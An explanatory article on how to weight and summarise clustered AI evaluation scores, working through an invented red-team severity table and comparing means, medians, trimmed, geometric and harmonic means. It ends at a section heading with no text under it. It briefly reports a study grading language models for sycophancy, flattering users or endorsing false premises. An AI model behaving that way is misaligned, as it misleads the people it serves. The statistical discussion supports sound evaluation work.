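# Choosing a summary statistic for AI evaluation scores when the data are clustered

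## Evaluation scores and why they come in clusters

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer, a government institute or an outside researcher runs on an AI system to learn what it can do or how it misbehaves. For a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, the test is usually a list of prompts. The model answers each prompt, a person or another program grades the answers, and the evaluator gets hundreds or thousands of scores. Evaluators usually publish only a summary of these scores, most often the mean. People who never see the individual scores then use the summary to rank models or to argue that a new version is safe enough to release.

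The choice of summary matters because the mean of all the scores and the mean of the worst tenth can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The scores also tend to depend on one another. Test authors write several questions about one text, or reword one harmful request ten ways, and a model that fails on one of these will often fail on the others. An evaluator who treats the scores as independent will therefore overstate the precision of the results.

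### What one score is

The simplest score is a pass or a fail, which evaluators write as 1 or 0. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, scores every attempt at a task as a success or a failure in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

For harmful or undesirable behaviour, a grade is often more informative than a pass/fail verdict. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a language model grade 8,830 answers from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, on a scale from 1 (the model refuses or stays neutral) to 5 (it enthusiastically endorses a false or harmful premise). The same judge's refuse-or-comply verdict explained only 29 percent of the variance in its sycophancy grades, so a pass/fail table would have lost most of the variation. The exact share deserves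 some caution because Keough is an independent researcher and the judge was one of the models under test. But it is plausible that the verdict misses much of the variation, since a model can decline a request and still flatter the person who made it. A score like Keough's, where higher means worse, is a *severity score*, and the worked figures in later sections all use severity scores.

Evaluators also run the same prompt several times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer differently each time. The prompt's score is the success rate, so 6 passes in 8 attempts gives 0.75. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) ran sets of attack prompts 25 times on each of two small models and counted the successes for each prompt.

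Evaluation results go into a table with one row per answer and columns for the prompt, the attempt, the model version and the score. The number of rows doesn't show how they are grouped. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the data as nested: repeated answers sit within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. Several models usually answer the same questions, too. METR's test suite has about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each, so a single model produces some 1,800 rows, but the tasks belong to only about 80 families of similar tasks.

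Some of the clustering is accidental. Keough's design called for 8,400 answers (350 prompts, eight model variants, three sets of instructions), but the table has 8,830 rows because somebody re-ran 136 of the combinations, apparently after failed batches. Of these, 87 appear five times and so count five times in every mean. Keough had to check how much this mattered. With one row per combination, the mean for the models without special instructions moves only from 2.21 to 2.22.

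### Where clusters come from

A *cluster* is a group of scores that may depend on one another. Reading-comprehension tests are the standard example. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that a test called DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. If a model misreads a passage, it is liable to get several answers wrong for the same reason.

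Translation also produces clusters. MGSM, a test of school arithmetic, has 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 problems into ten languages. A model that cannot solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Swahili too, but it may also fail in Swahili for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Scores on different translations of the same problem are therefore strongly but not perfectly correlated.

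Safety tests can contain several paraphrases of one harmful request. In a *red-team* test, the evaluator plays the attacker and tries to draw harmful answers out of a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence of safety a clean result on such a test can supply, assuming that the trials are approximately independent. That assumption may not hold because, as Llewellyn and colleagues point out, attackers often build their prompts step by step around a weakness they have already found. They estimate that treating all the prompts in such a set as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They inferred the clusters from the similarity of the prompts' wording, a modelling choice that a later section discusses.

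Repeated answers to one prompt form the tightest cluster, since only the model's random choice of words differs between them. If the table includes several versions of one model, their scores will probably be similar too, because the versions share much of their training.

Clusters can be nested inside larger clusters. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much the verdicts of language models acting as graders change when only the wording of their instructions changes. It first treated each test item as a unit, but its 250 relevance items came from 50 topics, and its 250 factuality items came from 125 source records that each supplied one true and one false statement. When the paper recalculated the uncertainty with whole topics and records as the units, every conclusion held. Clustering therefore does not always overturn a result, but the number of rows alone is not enough to tell how much evidence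 there is.

### Estimand, standard error and confidence interval

In statistics, an *estimand* is the quantity that a reported number is supposed to estimate. For example, an evaluator might use the mean severity of 20 answers to estimate the mean severity of a model's answers to all the harmful requests that its users will send. The second mean is the estimand, and nobody will ever observe it directly.

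Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrowed the idea of an estimand from clinical trials, where regulators expect researchers to state exactly which effect of a drug they want to estimate. In one of their examples, a test of whether models follow formatting instructions, Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88 percent of the easy questions and 36 percent of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80 and 45 percent. Mistral is ahead by half a point on an even mix of easy and hard questions, and Llama is clearly better on a mostly easy mix. The question of which model follows instructions better can't be answered until the mix is specified. In *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of its guidance on evaluation statistics, the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the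 wider universe of questions like them. These are different estimands, even when the same average estimates both.

An estimate differs from its estimand because another set of prompts would have produced other scores. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that difference. It is the standard deviation that the estimates would have if the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh prompts. A 95 percent *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that would contain the estimand in about 95 of 100 such repetitions. For a mean of many independent scores, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean. In Miller's example, an invented model answers 65.5 percent of 5,000 independent questions correctly. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 64 to 67 percent.

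This assumes, as Miller states openly, that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Test authors seldom draw questions at random, so the assumption is a convenience, and no interval protects against a set of prompts that looks nothing like what users send. But the assumption is useful for thinking about what a fresh draw would contain. For DROP, it would be a new set of passages, each with its own batch of questions, rather than 9,622 unconnected questions.

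### Ten near-copies against ten unrelated prompts

An average of ten scores varies less than a single score because chance highs and lows partly cancel, which they can do only if they arise independently.

If scores on a severity scale have a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean score for ten unrelated prompts has a standard error of 3 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.95. If the ten prompts are instead near-copies of one prompt, and the model's answers always get the same score, the mean equals any one of the scores and its standard error is 3, the same as for a single prompt. A hundred copies would not reduce the standard error, because they would only measure severity for that one request and add no information about other requests.

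Real clusters lie between these extremes, and the *intra-cluster correlation* says where. It is the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. Statisticians often define it as a share of variance,

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between clusters and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains the ends of the scale with examination grades. At 1, all the students in a seminar group have the same grade, although one group's grade may differ from another's. At 0, the grades are independent, and knowing a student's group is no help in guessing the grade.

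Even a low correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the amount of information in a set of scores. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures*, a paper on medical statistics, classifies every value under 0.50 as low. Keough's table holds about 25 answers to each prompt. If the true correlation were 0.2, clusters of that size would make the 8,830 answers worth only about as much as 1,500 independent ones.

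The effect of clustering varied widely in Miller's measurements on Anthropic models. Accounting for passages tripled the standard error on DROP but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. Part of the difference arises because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has a little over three. The rest comes from how strongly scores on the same passage are correlated, which evaluators have to estimate from their own data. A later section explains the formulas.

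Evaluators need paraphrases to test whether a model still refuses when a request is reworded. Paraphrases are a poor substitute for new requests only when the score is meant to cover requests in general.

### A red-team test with 20 scores

The rest of the discussion uses one invented data set. An evaluator writes five harmful requests, rewords each in two to eight ways, and collects one answer to each of the 20 resulting prompts. A grader scores every answer for severity from 0 (harmless) to 10 (full, usable help with the request).

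| Prompt family | Severity scores | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| C | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 4 |
| D | 2, 4 | 2 |
| E | 8, 10 | 2 |

Most of the answers are mild. The two severe scores, the 8 and the 10, both come from family E, so the evaluator found one weak spot and tested it twice. Someone who saw only the list of 20 scores might conclude that one answer in ten is severe and count the two scores as separate evidence. Both might have been absent if the evaluator had written a different fifth request. Severe answers might also have filled close to half the table, with the same model, if family E had received eight rewordings and family A two.

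Scores within each family are close together. The mean of all 20 scores is 2, and the squared distances of the scores from it add up to 132. The squared distances of the scores from their own family's mean add up to 10. The remaining 122, or 92 percent of the total, is variation between families, which suggests an intra-cluster correlation near 1. This share depends heavily on family E and falls to 62 percent without it.

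The data set is small so that a reader can verify every figure by hand, but a real test should use more than five clusters. With few clusters, the usual corrections for clustering tend to produce standard errors that are too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters from the econometricians Cameron and Miller (a different Miller).

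Binette and Reiter recommend an order of work that suits even this small table. The evaluator first decides whether the number should describe these 20 prompts, other wordings of the same five requests, or harmful requests in general, and whether family A, with eight prompts, should count four times as much as family E. The evaluator then chooses the statistic, which will differ depending on whether the concern is the typical answer or family E. Uncertainty comes last because it depends on both choices. A standard error describes how much the result would vary if the evaluator ran the test again, and until the population is fixed, it is unclear whether another run would use new wordings of these five requests or five new requests.

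## Choosing the population and the weights

Every average of evaluation scores uses weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. The plain mean of the 20 red-team scores weights each score equally, so family A, with eight scores, gets 40 percent of the weight and family E, with two, gets 10 percent. These weights determine the estimand because they define which population of answers the average describes.

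### Picking a question or picking a family

The two usual choices correspond to two ways of drawing a score at random. Under *question weighting*, the evaluator puts all 20 prompts in a hat and draws one. Under *cluster weighting*, the evaluator first draws one of the five families and then one prompt from within it. Each score in family A then has a weight of one fortieth (a fifth times an eighth), while each score in family E has a tenth. If family $g$ has $n_g$ scores with mean $\bar y_g$, and there are $N$ scores in $G$ families, the two means are

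$$\bar y_{\text{question}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} n_g\,\bar y_g, \qquad \bar y_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} \bar y_g .$$

The family means are 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 9. The question-weighted mean is 2.0 and the cluster-weighted mean is 3.1.

The weights affect other statistics too, such as the 0.9 quantile, which is the smallest score with at least 90 percent of the weight at or below it. Eighteen of the 20 scores are 4 or lower, so the question-weighted quantile is 4. Under cluster weighting, those 18 scores hold only 80 percent of the weight. Adding the 8 from family E brings the total to 90 percent, so the quantile is 8, the score of a severe answer.

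Medical researchers face this choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) imagine a treatment that has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 people and an effect of 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 across participants and 3 across clusters. If the aim is to reduce deaths, they recommend the participant average, since it gives the effect on the population. If the aim is to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average across doctors may also be of interest.

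In a red-team test, the number of rewordings in a family usually reflects how long someone spent writing them. That is a poor reason to count family A four times as much as family E, so cluster weighting is the better default. Question weighting makes more sense if the sizes reflect something real, for instance if the evaluator sampled prompts from a log and then sorted them into families.

### Informative cluster size

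The two means differ only if large families tend to score differently from small ones. Statisticians call this *informative cluster size*. For means, the gap has an exact formula:

$$\bar y_{\text{question}} - \bar y_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_g, \bar y_g)}{\bar n},$$

where $\bar n$ is the average family size and the covariance is taken over the families, dividing by $G$. Here the covariance is −4.4 and the average size is 4, which gives the gap of −1.1. If all the families had the same size, or if size had no linear relation to severity, the gap would be zero.

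A negative covariance is likely when a red team writes many variants of a request the model handles easily, perhaps because they are quick to write. The covariance can also be positive, because attackers who build on a weakness they have already found will produce large families with high scores. Question weighting will then make the model look worse than cluster weighting does. Kahan and colleagues describe a similar artefact in medicine, where the better-performing hospitals may also be better at recruiting patients into the trial.

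This problem affects comparisons between two models less than it affects the scores themselves. If a new version of the model scores half a point lower in every family, its mean improves by half a point under either weighting, from 2.0 to 1.5 or from 3.1 to 2.6. If the developer instead repairs only family E, lowering its mean from 9 to 4, the improvement is 0.5 with question weighting and 1.0 with cluster weighting. Kahan and colleagues show that, for differences in means, the two estimands are equal unless the *effect* varies with cluster size. With odds ratios, the two weightings can give different results even when the odds ratio is the same in every cluster, if the underlying outcomes vary with cluster size.

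A regression program can also set the weights without the analyst noticing. Mixed-effects models, which give each cluster its own random level, weight clusters by the inverse of their variance. For a simple mean, this makes a family's weight proportional to $n_g/(1+(n_g-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation. This gives question weighting at $\rho = 0$ and cluster weighting at $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the red-team mean is 2.8, which is neither the mean over prompts nor the mean over families. Kahan and colleagues warn that collecting more data does not remove this bias.

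### When reweighting leaves the target unchanged

Sometimes a change of weights alters the estimate only by chance, and the estimand stays put. Yomakou, Taamouti and Tsyawo (2026), in *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters*, give the condition in terms of an *estimating equation*, an equation summed over the data whose solution is the estimate. For the mean, each score $y$ contributes $y - \theta$, and the value of $\theta$ that brings the sum to zero is the mean. Write $\bar\psi_g(\theta)$ for the average contribution of cluster $g$, and $\pi_g$ for the weight on that cluster. The target is the solution of

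$$\sum_g \pi_g\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\psi_g(\theta)\big] = 0,$$

with $\pi_g = n_g/N$ for question weighting and $\pi_g = 1/G$ for cluster weighting.

The *common-zero condition* holds when every cluster's expected contribution is zero at the same value of $\theta$. The weighted sum is then zero there too, whatever the weights. The paper separately requires that the weighted equation have no other solution. No weaker condition keeps the target the same for every choice of weights, because an evaluator could put nearly all the weight on one cluster and move the solution toward the value where that cluster's own equation is zero.

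The choice of population determines whether the red-team data could meet the condition. If the estimand concerns these five requests, each family has its own expected severity, near 0.5 for A and near 9 for E, and the condition clearly fails. If the five requests are instead a random draw from a wider population, each family's expected severity is an average over all the requests that could have been drawn in its place. The condition for the mean then holds as long as families of eight are, on average, as severe as families of two. Five families provide little evidence for or against that.

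The condition applies to each statistic separately. If families share a median but have very different upper tails, reweighting would shift the 0.9 quantile without changing the median.

Economists often get a common zero from theory, or from a design that assigns whole clusters to a treatment at random. AI evaluators rarely have either, so they should normally assume that changing the weights changes the question. The choice can matter even in economics. Yomakou and colleagues re-analysed a study of Brazilian schools that asked whether a change of the party in power lowers pupils' test scores. For eighth-graders, in the specification with the widest data window and full controls, weighting by student gives an effect of −0.049, which is significant at the 5 percent level. Weighting every municipality equally gives −0.021, which is not significant. If the common-zero condition holds, both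 numbers estimate the same effect and the gap is sampling error, which very large municipalities can increase (a later section returns to them). If it fails, the first number estimates the effect for the typical student and the second estimates the effect for the typical municipality. The gap is only about one standard error, so I would not treat it as strong evidence for either interpretation.

### These questions or questions like them

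Weights determine how much each family counts, but the evaluator must also decide whether the families represent only themselves or a wider population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's announcement, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* on the fixed questions from *generalised accuracy* across the wider universe of questions.

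Generalised accuracy has the wider interval because it carries an extra source of error. Suppose a test has $K$ questions and the model answers each one $m$ times. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between questions in the model's success rate, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between repeated answers to one question. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Km}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{generalised}} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Km}.$$

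On a fixed benchmark, the score can change only because of randomness in the model's answers. With a fresh set of questions, it can also change because the questions might happen to be easier or harder. With 200 questions, five answers to each, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.15$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.05$, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for the fixed benchmark and 2.8 for fresh questions. Fifty answers per question would reduce the standard error to 0.2 for the fixed benchmark, but only to 2.7 for fresh questions.

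NIST found this pattern when it tested 22 language models. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a leaderboard can support the claim that one model did better on its questions without supporting the claim that the model is better at questions of that kind. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalised accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes the differences between questions. (NIST also fits mixed models, which narrow the intervals for generalised accuracy at the price of further assumptions.)

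Two tasks with the same average score can also differ in how well their results generalize to new questions. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. Repeating the same table problems would therefore change the average relatively little, while using a new set could change it more.

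A third possible population for the red-team test, between these two, is other wordings of the same five requests. With the families fixed, the variation within them gives the question-weighted mean a standard error of only about 0.2. That standard error doesn't apply to harmful requests in general, because it leaves out the effect of which families were chosen. Without family E, the question-weighted mean would have been 1.2 instead of 2.0, and the cluster-weighted mean 1.6 instead of 3.1.

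### Weights from expected use and from potential harm

Question weighting and cluster weighting may not match how the model is used after release, so an evaluator can take weights from outside the test. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) defines the estimand as a weighted average over groups of test items, with weights that may come from deployment logs, policy priorities or a mixture chosen for scientific reasons. The evaluator decides separately where to collect data. A red team that suspects a weakness in family E can write 50 rewordings for family E and still give it 1 percent of the weight. The extra data improve the estimate for that family without changing the estimand.

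The table below applies four sets of weights to the same scores. The use and harm weights are invented.

| Family | Mean severity | Question weight | Cluster weight | Use weight | Harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| B | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| D | 3 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| E | 9 | 10% | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| **Weighted mean** | | **2.0** | **3.1** | **1.0** | **5.5** |

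Usage weights are defensible when the claim is about what ordinary users will experience and the evaluator has logs from a similar product with similar users. Equal weights can misrepresent that experience. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80 percent of the distance a person crosses, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If the spans are gaps in the model's knowledge, users will run into the large gaps more often than a count of gaps suggests. This assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly, but users who learn where the model fails may avoid those areas.

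An attacker who discovers family E will send nothing else, and will see an average severity of 9 rather than 1.0. Weights taken from past usage logs are therefore a weak basis for a claim about deliberate misuse.

Harm weights make sense when the severity scale misses a difference in consequences. Full help with picking a lock and full help with making a poison might both score 10, and a policymaker could reasonably want the second to count for more. But if the graders already took consequences into account, harm weights count them twice. The resulting 5.5 also reflects the policymaker's priorities, so it does not estimate the average severity of the answers users will receive.

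In both cases the evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the scores, because different weights could give a mean severity anywhere from 0.5 to 9 in this test.

Reweighting doesn't always change a ranking. Hait applied three sets of weights to the results of 15 language models on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects: equal weight per subject, equal weight per question, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The leading model's score ranged from 77.6 to 79.7 percent, but the order of all 15 models stayed the same. This result is mildly reassuring at best, because Hait describes the three sets of weights as deliberately similar.

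An evaluator who can't settle on one set of weights can publish a result for each family and let readers combine them. Precise guarantees for every group require more data, though. In one of Hait's simulations, with four groups of items, finding the better of two systems took a median of 965 paired comparisons when the weights were fixed in advance, and 4,520 under the best design that kept a valid interval for every group.

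### Averages of averages

Many evaluators never choose weights because their software has a default. The lm-evaluation-harness documentation page *groups and benchmarks* describes a setting that weights each subtask by its number of questions unless the user turns it off. A subtask with 200 questions then counts four times as much as one with 50. With the setting off, the two count equally. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for its testing program Inspect, describes a function that reports a score for each group and an overall score, which can be calculated from either the samples or the groups.

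A dashboard that shows one row per group and averages the rows gives equal weight to each cluster instead of each question. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, says on a help page that its display averages the experiment averages regardless of how many examples each experiment contains, and that this makes comparisons inaccurate when the data sets differ in size. The comparisons are inaccurate only if every example should count equally, but a reader who doesn't know about the default can't tell which estimand the display shows.

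Averaging the rows also makes the result depend on how the evaluator drew the groups. If the evaluator splits family A into two families of four, each with a mean of 0.5, the average of the family means drops from 3.1 to 2.7, although no score has changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks, acknowledges that its own method has the same weakness, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight.

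An average over groups can leave some groups out. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark for language models, uses sources that range from all harmless prompts to all attacks. Its average over sources skips any source with only one kind of prompt if the metric is undefined there, which gives that source zero weight. *Gate AI* also reports the pooled figure and treats a large gap between the two as a reason to examine the individual sources. *EgoIntent* (2026), a video benchmark, goes further by defining its averages over steps, scenes and source videos as separate estimands, with the step-level average as the default.

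To get a cluster-weighted quantile, the evaluator has to go back to the individual scores, attach the weights, and find the quantile of the whole weighted set. Averaging the rows does not give the same answer. The 0.9 quantiles within the five red-team families are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which average 4, but the cluster-weighted 0.9 quantile is 8.

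## Means, medians and trimmed means

After weighting the answers, the evaluator still has to summarize them in one number. Most evaluators want that number to describe typical performance. The examples below weight the 20 red-team scores equally.

### The arithmetic mean and the failure rate

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number,

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i ,$$

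and it suits questions about totals. The red-team scores have a mean of 2, so the severities of a thousand answers from the same population would add up to about 2,000. The median gives no such total. Every point also counts the same wherever it falls on the scale. The mean rises by 0.05 when one of the 20 answers goes from 0 to 1, and by the same amount when one goes from 9 to 10.

Equal steps are a strong assumption for a severity scale. A grader who gives 5 for partial help with a crime and 10 for full help has ranked the two answers, but has not established that full help does twice as much harm. If a policymaker changed the 8 and the 10 in family E to 80 and 100, the mean would rise from 2.0 to 10.1, although the model's answers would be the same.

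A *failure rate* avoids part of this problem because it needs only a threshold. It is the arithmetic mean of scores that are 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The red-team failure rate is 10 percent if a severity of 5 or more counts as a failure, and 40 percent if the threshold is 2. The rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also publishes the threshold.

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0 of a safety benchmark that grades chatbots on a failure rate. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, sends each system prompts from 12 hazard categories, and a set of language models labels every answer as violating or not. The benchmark then compares the percentage of violating answers with that of a reference system. A system with less than 0.1 percent violating answers is Excellent regardless of the reference. For all others the grade depends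 on the ratio of the two percentages:

| Violation rate divided by the reference's rate | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Very Good |
| between 0.5 and 1.5 | Good |
| from 1.5 to just under 3 | Fair |
| 3 or more | Poor |

The reference rate is the higher of the violation rates of the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system with 2 percent violating answers is graded Fair if the reference rate is 1 percent and Good if it is 1.5 percent. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference rate to fall over time, so a system could get a lower grade without changing.

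Because the labels are yes or no, a mild lapse counts the same as a complete set of instructions for a weapon. Ghosh and colleagues list a graded label as a possible improvement. They consider mistakes by the labelling models the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the labelling to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, even though this marks many safe answers as unsafe, and the resulting error band can span more than one grade. The reference system's rate has the same bias, which offsets much of the effect on the grades.

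### The median and the interquartile mean

The median is the middle score. With 20 scores, it is the average of the tenth and eleventh when sorted, and in the red-team data both are 1. Only the order of the other scores matters, so changing the 8 and the 10 to 80 and 100 would leave the median at 1.

The *interquartile mean* is a compromise between the median and the mean. The evaluator discards the lowest quarter of the scores and the highest quarter, then averages the rest. If $Q(u)$ is the $u$ quantile, then

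$$\text{IQM} = 2\int_{0.25}^{0.75} Q(u)\,du .$$

In the red-team data, the lowest quarter is five zeros and the highest quarter is 10, 8, 4, 3 and 2. Removing both leaves seven ones and three twos, with a mean of 1.3. Statisticians call a mean calculated this way a *trimmed mean*. Trimming nothing gives the ordinary mean, and trimming almost half from each end gives the median.

The table shows how the summaries respond when the severe answers change.

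| Summary | All 20 scores | Family E repaired to 4 and 4 | Family E removed | All eight scores above 1 raised to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.35 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Failure rate (5 or more) | 10% | 10% → 0% | 0% | 40% |

If a developer fixed family E, the worst problem in the test, neither the median nor the interquartile mean would change. In the last column, the median is still 1 even though 40 percent of the answers give an attacker everything.

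The two robust summaries are even less informative for pass-or-fail scores. The median is 0 whenever fewer than half the answers fail. The interquartile mean is 0 when the failure rate $p$ is below a quarter, and $2p - 0.5$ when $p$ is between a quarter and three quarters. A model that fails 1 percent of a safety test and a model that fails 20 percent would both get 0 on both summaries.

### Where robustness helps

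The interquartile mean entered AI evaluation through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers compare learning algorithms by training each one several times on a set of video games. They rescale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, and usually report the mean or median over the games.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues tested how reliable median scores are when they come from only a few runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, where most published results used three to five runs. They repeatedly drew small random sets from these runs and recomputed the median each time, to see what other research teams might have reported.

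The medians varied so much that an algorithm called DER may be better than its rival OTR, which had a higher published score. Reliably detecting a 25 percent improvement took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10 percent improvement took about 100. Small sets of runs also produced biased medians. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median shifted by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a competitor. The interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals and needed fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

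The ordinary mean had a different problem. On a larger test with 55 games, two algorithms scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*. For each algorithm, that score alone adds about 0.9 to the mean over all the games, almost as much as human-level play on every game would. Leaving it out gives a better idea of how the algorithm will do on the other 54 games.

Red-team scores, by contrast, should not be trimmed, because the unusual answers are the ones the evaluator was looking for. Trimming the top quarter removes family E completely. It would remove a 10 that a grader gave to a harmless answer by mistake, but it would also remove a real 10. A better way to catch such mistakes is to reread the highest-scoring answers, which are few enough to read in most safety tests.

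Robust summaries can hide poor results in game benchmarks too. Agarwal and colleagues also computed the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of human level, with no credit for exceeding it. Recent algorithms generally looked better than older ones on the median and interquartile mean, but they seemed to do worse on games where they were still below human level.

### Geometric and harmonic means

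Some results are ratios, such as how many times faster a program has become. For these, evaluators often use the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores:

$$\text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln x_i\right).$$

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed of kernels written by language models with that of existing ones. Kernels are small programs that carry out one operation on an AI chip. Suppose a new kernel is twice as fast in one test and half as fast in another. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like a gain. The geometric mean is 1, so the gain and the loss cancel. The analysis software can also compute the median and interquartile mean, but the main tables give the geometric mean.

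When ratios are averaged with the arithmetic mean, the choice of baseline can also change which system looks slower. Suppose model X needs 1 second for one task and 4 for another, and model Y needs 2 seconds for each. Dividing Y's times by X's gives 2 and 0.5, so Y looks 25 percent slower on average. Dividing X's times by Y's gives 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25 percent slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 with either baseline, so neither model looks slower.

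The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals,

$$\text{HM} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i},$$

and it suits speeds over equal amounts of work. If a model answers 100 easy questions at 10 a minute and 100 hard ones at 2 a minute, the whole test takes 60 minutes. The overall speed is 3.3 answers a minute, which is the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean would be 6.

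Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, turns such examples into a general rule for computer performance. He separates two uses of a mean. When a researcher repeats a measurement to get a representative value, the choice of mean depends on how the data are distributed. For ranking systems, the choice depends on the property that the ranking should reward, and the distribution is irrelevant.

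The researcher first names the quantity that matters, such as total running time, and decides whether absolute or relative changes in it are important. If relative changes matter, the geometric mean is the right choice. If absolute changes matter, the researcher uses the arithmetic mean when the measured quantity is proportional to the one that matters, and the harmonic mean when it is inversely proportional. Someone who runs both tasks one after the other cares about total time, and would prefer Y because it takes 4 seconds while X takes 5. Someone who considers the tasks equally important, however long they take, would rate X and Y the same.

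This is a sensible order of work for AI evaluations too, but the rule leaves the evaluator with the hardest decision, which is whether to measure relative changes in right answers or in wrong ones. A rise in accuracy from 98 to 99 percent increases right answers by about 1 percent but halves the wrong ones. The rule also chooses only among three means, so it doesn't help an evaluator who is worried about the worst answers.

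### Zeros and the direction of the scale

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, because it makes the product zero. The red-team data contain five zeros, so their geometric mean is 0 regardless of the scores in family E. A common fix is to add a small constant to every score and subtract it from the result. Adding 1 gives 1.3 and adding 0.01 gives 0.5, so the constant largely determines the answer. Zeros are also a problem for the harmonic mean, because zero has no reciprocal.

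In a geometric mean, a tiny placeholder for a missing score is nearly as bad as a zero. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated the scores of several language benchmarks with geometric and harmonic means. Their table for one of these, XTREME, has 0.00001 in place of a missing human result. The human geometric mean of 93.2 evidently leaves that entry out, since including it would have given 1.7.

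Leaving out the failures creates a different problem, because systems may then be compared on different tasks. A kernel that gives wrong results has no useful speed-up, so Zang and colleagues average only over the tasks that each system solved. AutoKernel, a specialised agent running Qwen3.5-27b, has the highest overall speed-up, 1.02, but it solved 47 percent of the 210 tasks. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 solved 87 percent, with a speed-up of 0.78. Claude Code leads by 35 percent to 28 percent when the score is the share of all tasks with a correct kernel that is faster than the existing one. Zang and colleagues warn against ranking systems by speed-ups from different sets of tasks.

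Geometric and harmonic means give low scores extra influence, so their effect depends on the direction of the scale. They penalise a model for its weak spots on an accuracy scale, but reward it for its most harmless answers on a severity scale. Suppose one model's answers have severities of 2 and 8, and a second model's are both 5. The geometric means are 4 and 5, so the first model looks safer. If the evaluator converts severity to safety by subtracting each score from 10, the first model's scores become 8 and 2, and the second's stay at 5. The geometric means are still 4 and 5, but higher is now better, so the second model looks safer. The arithmetic mean is 5 for both models on either scale.

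### Whether the choice changes the ranking

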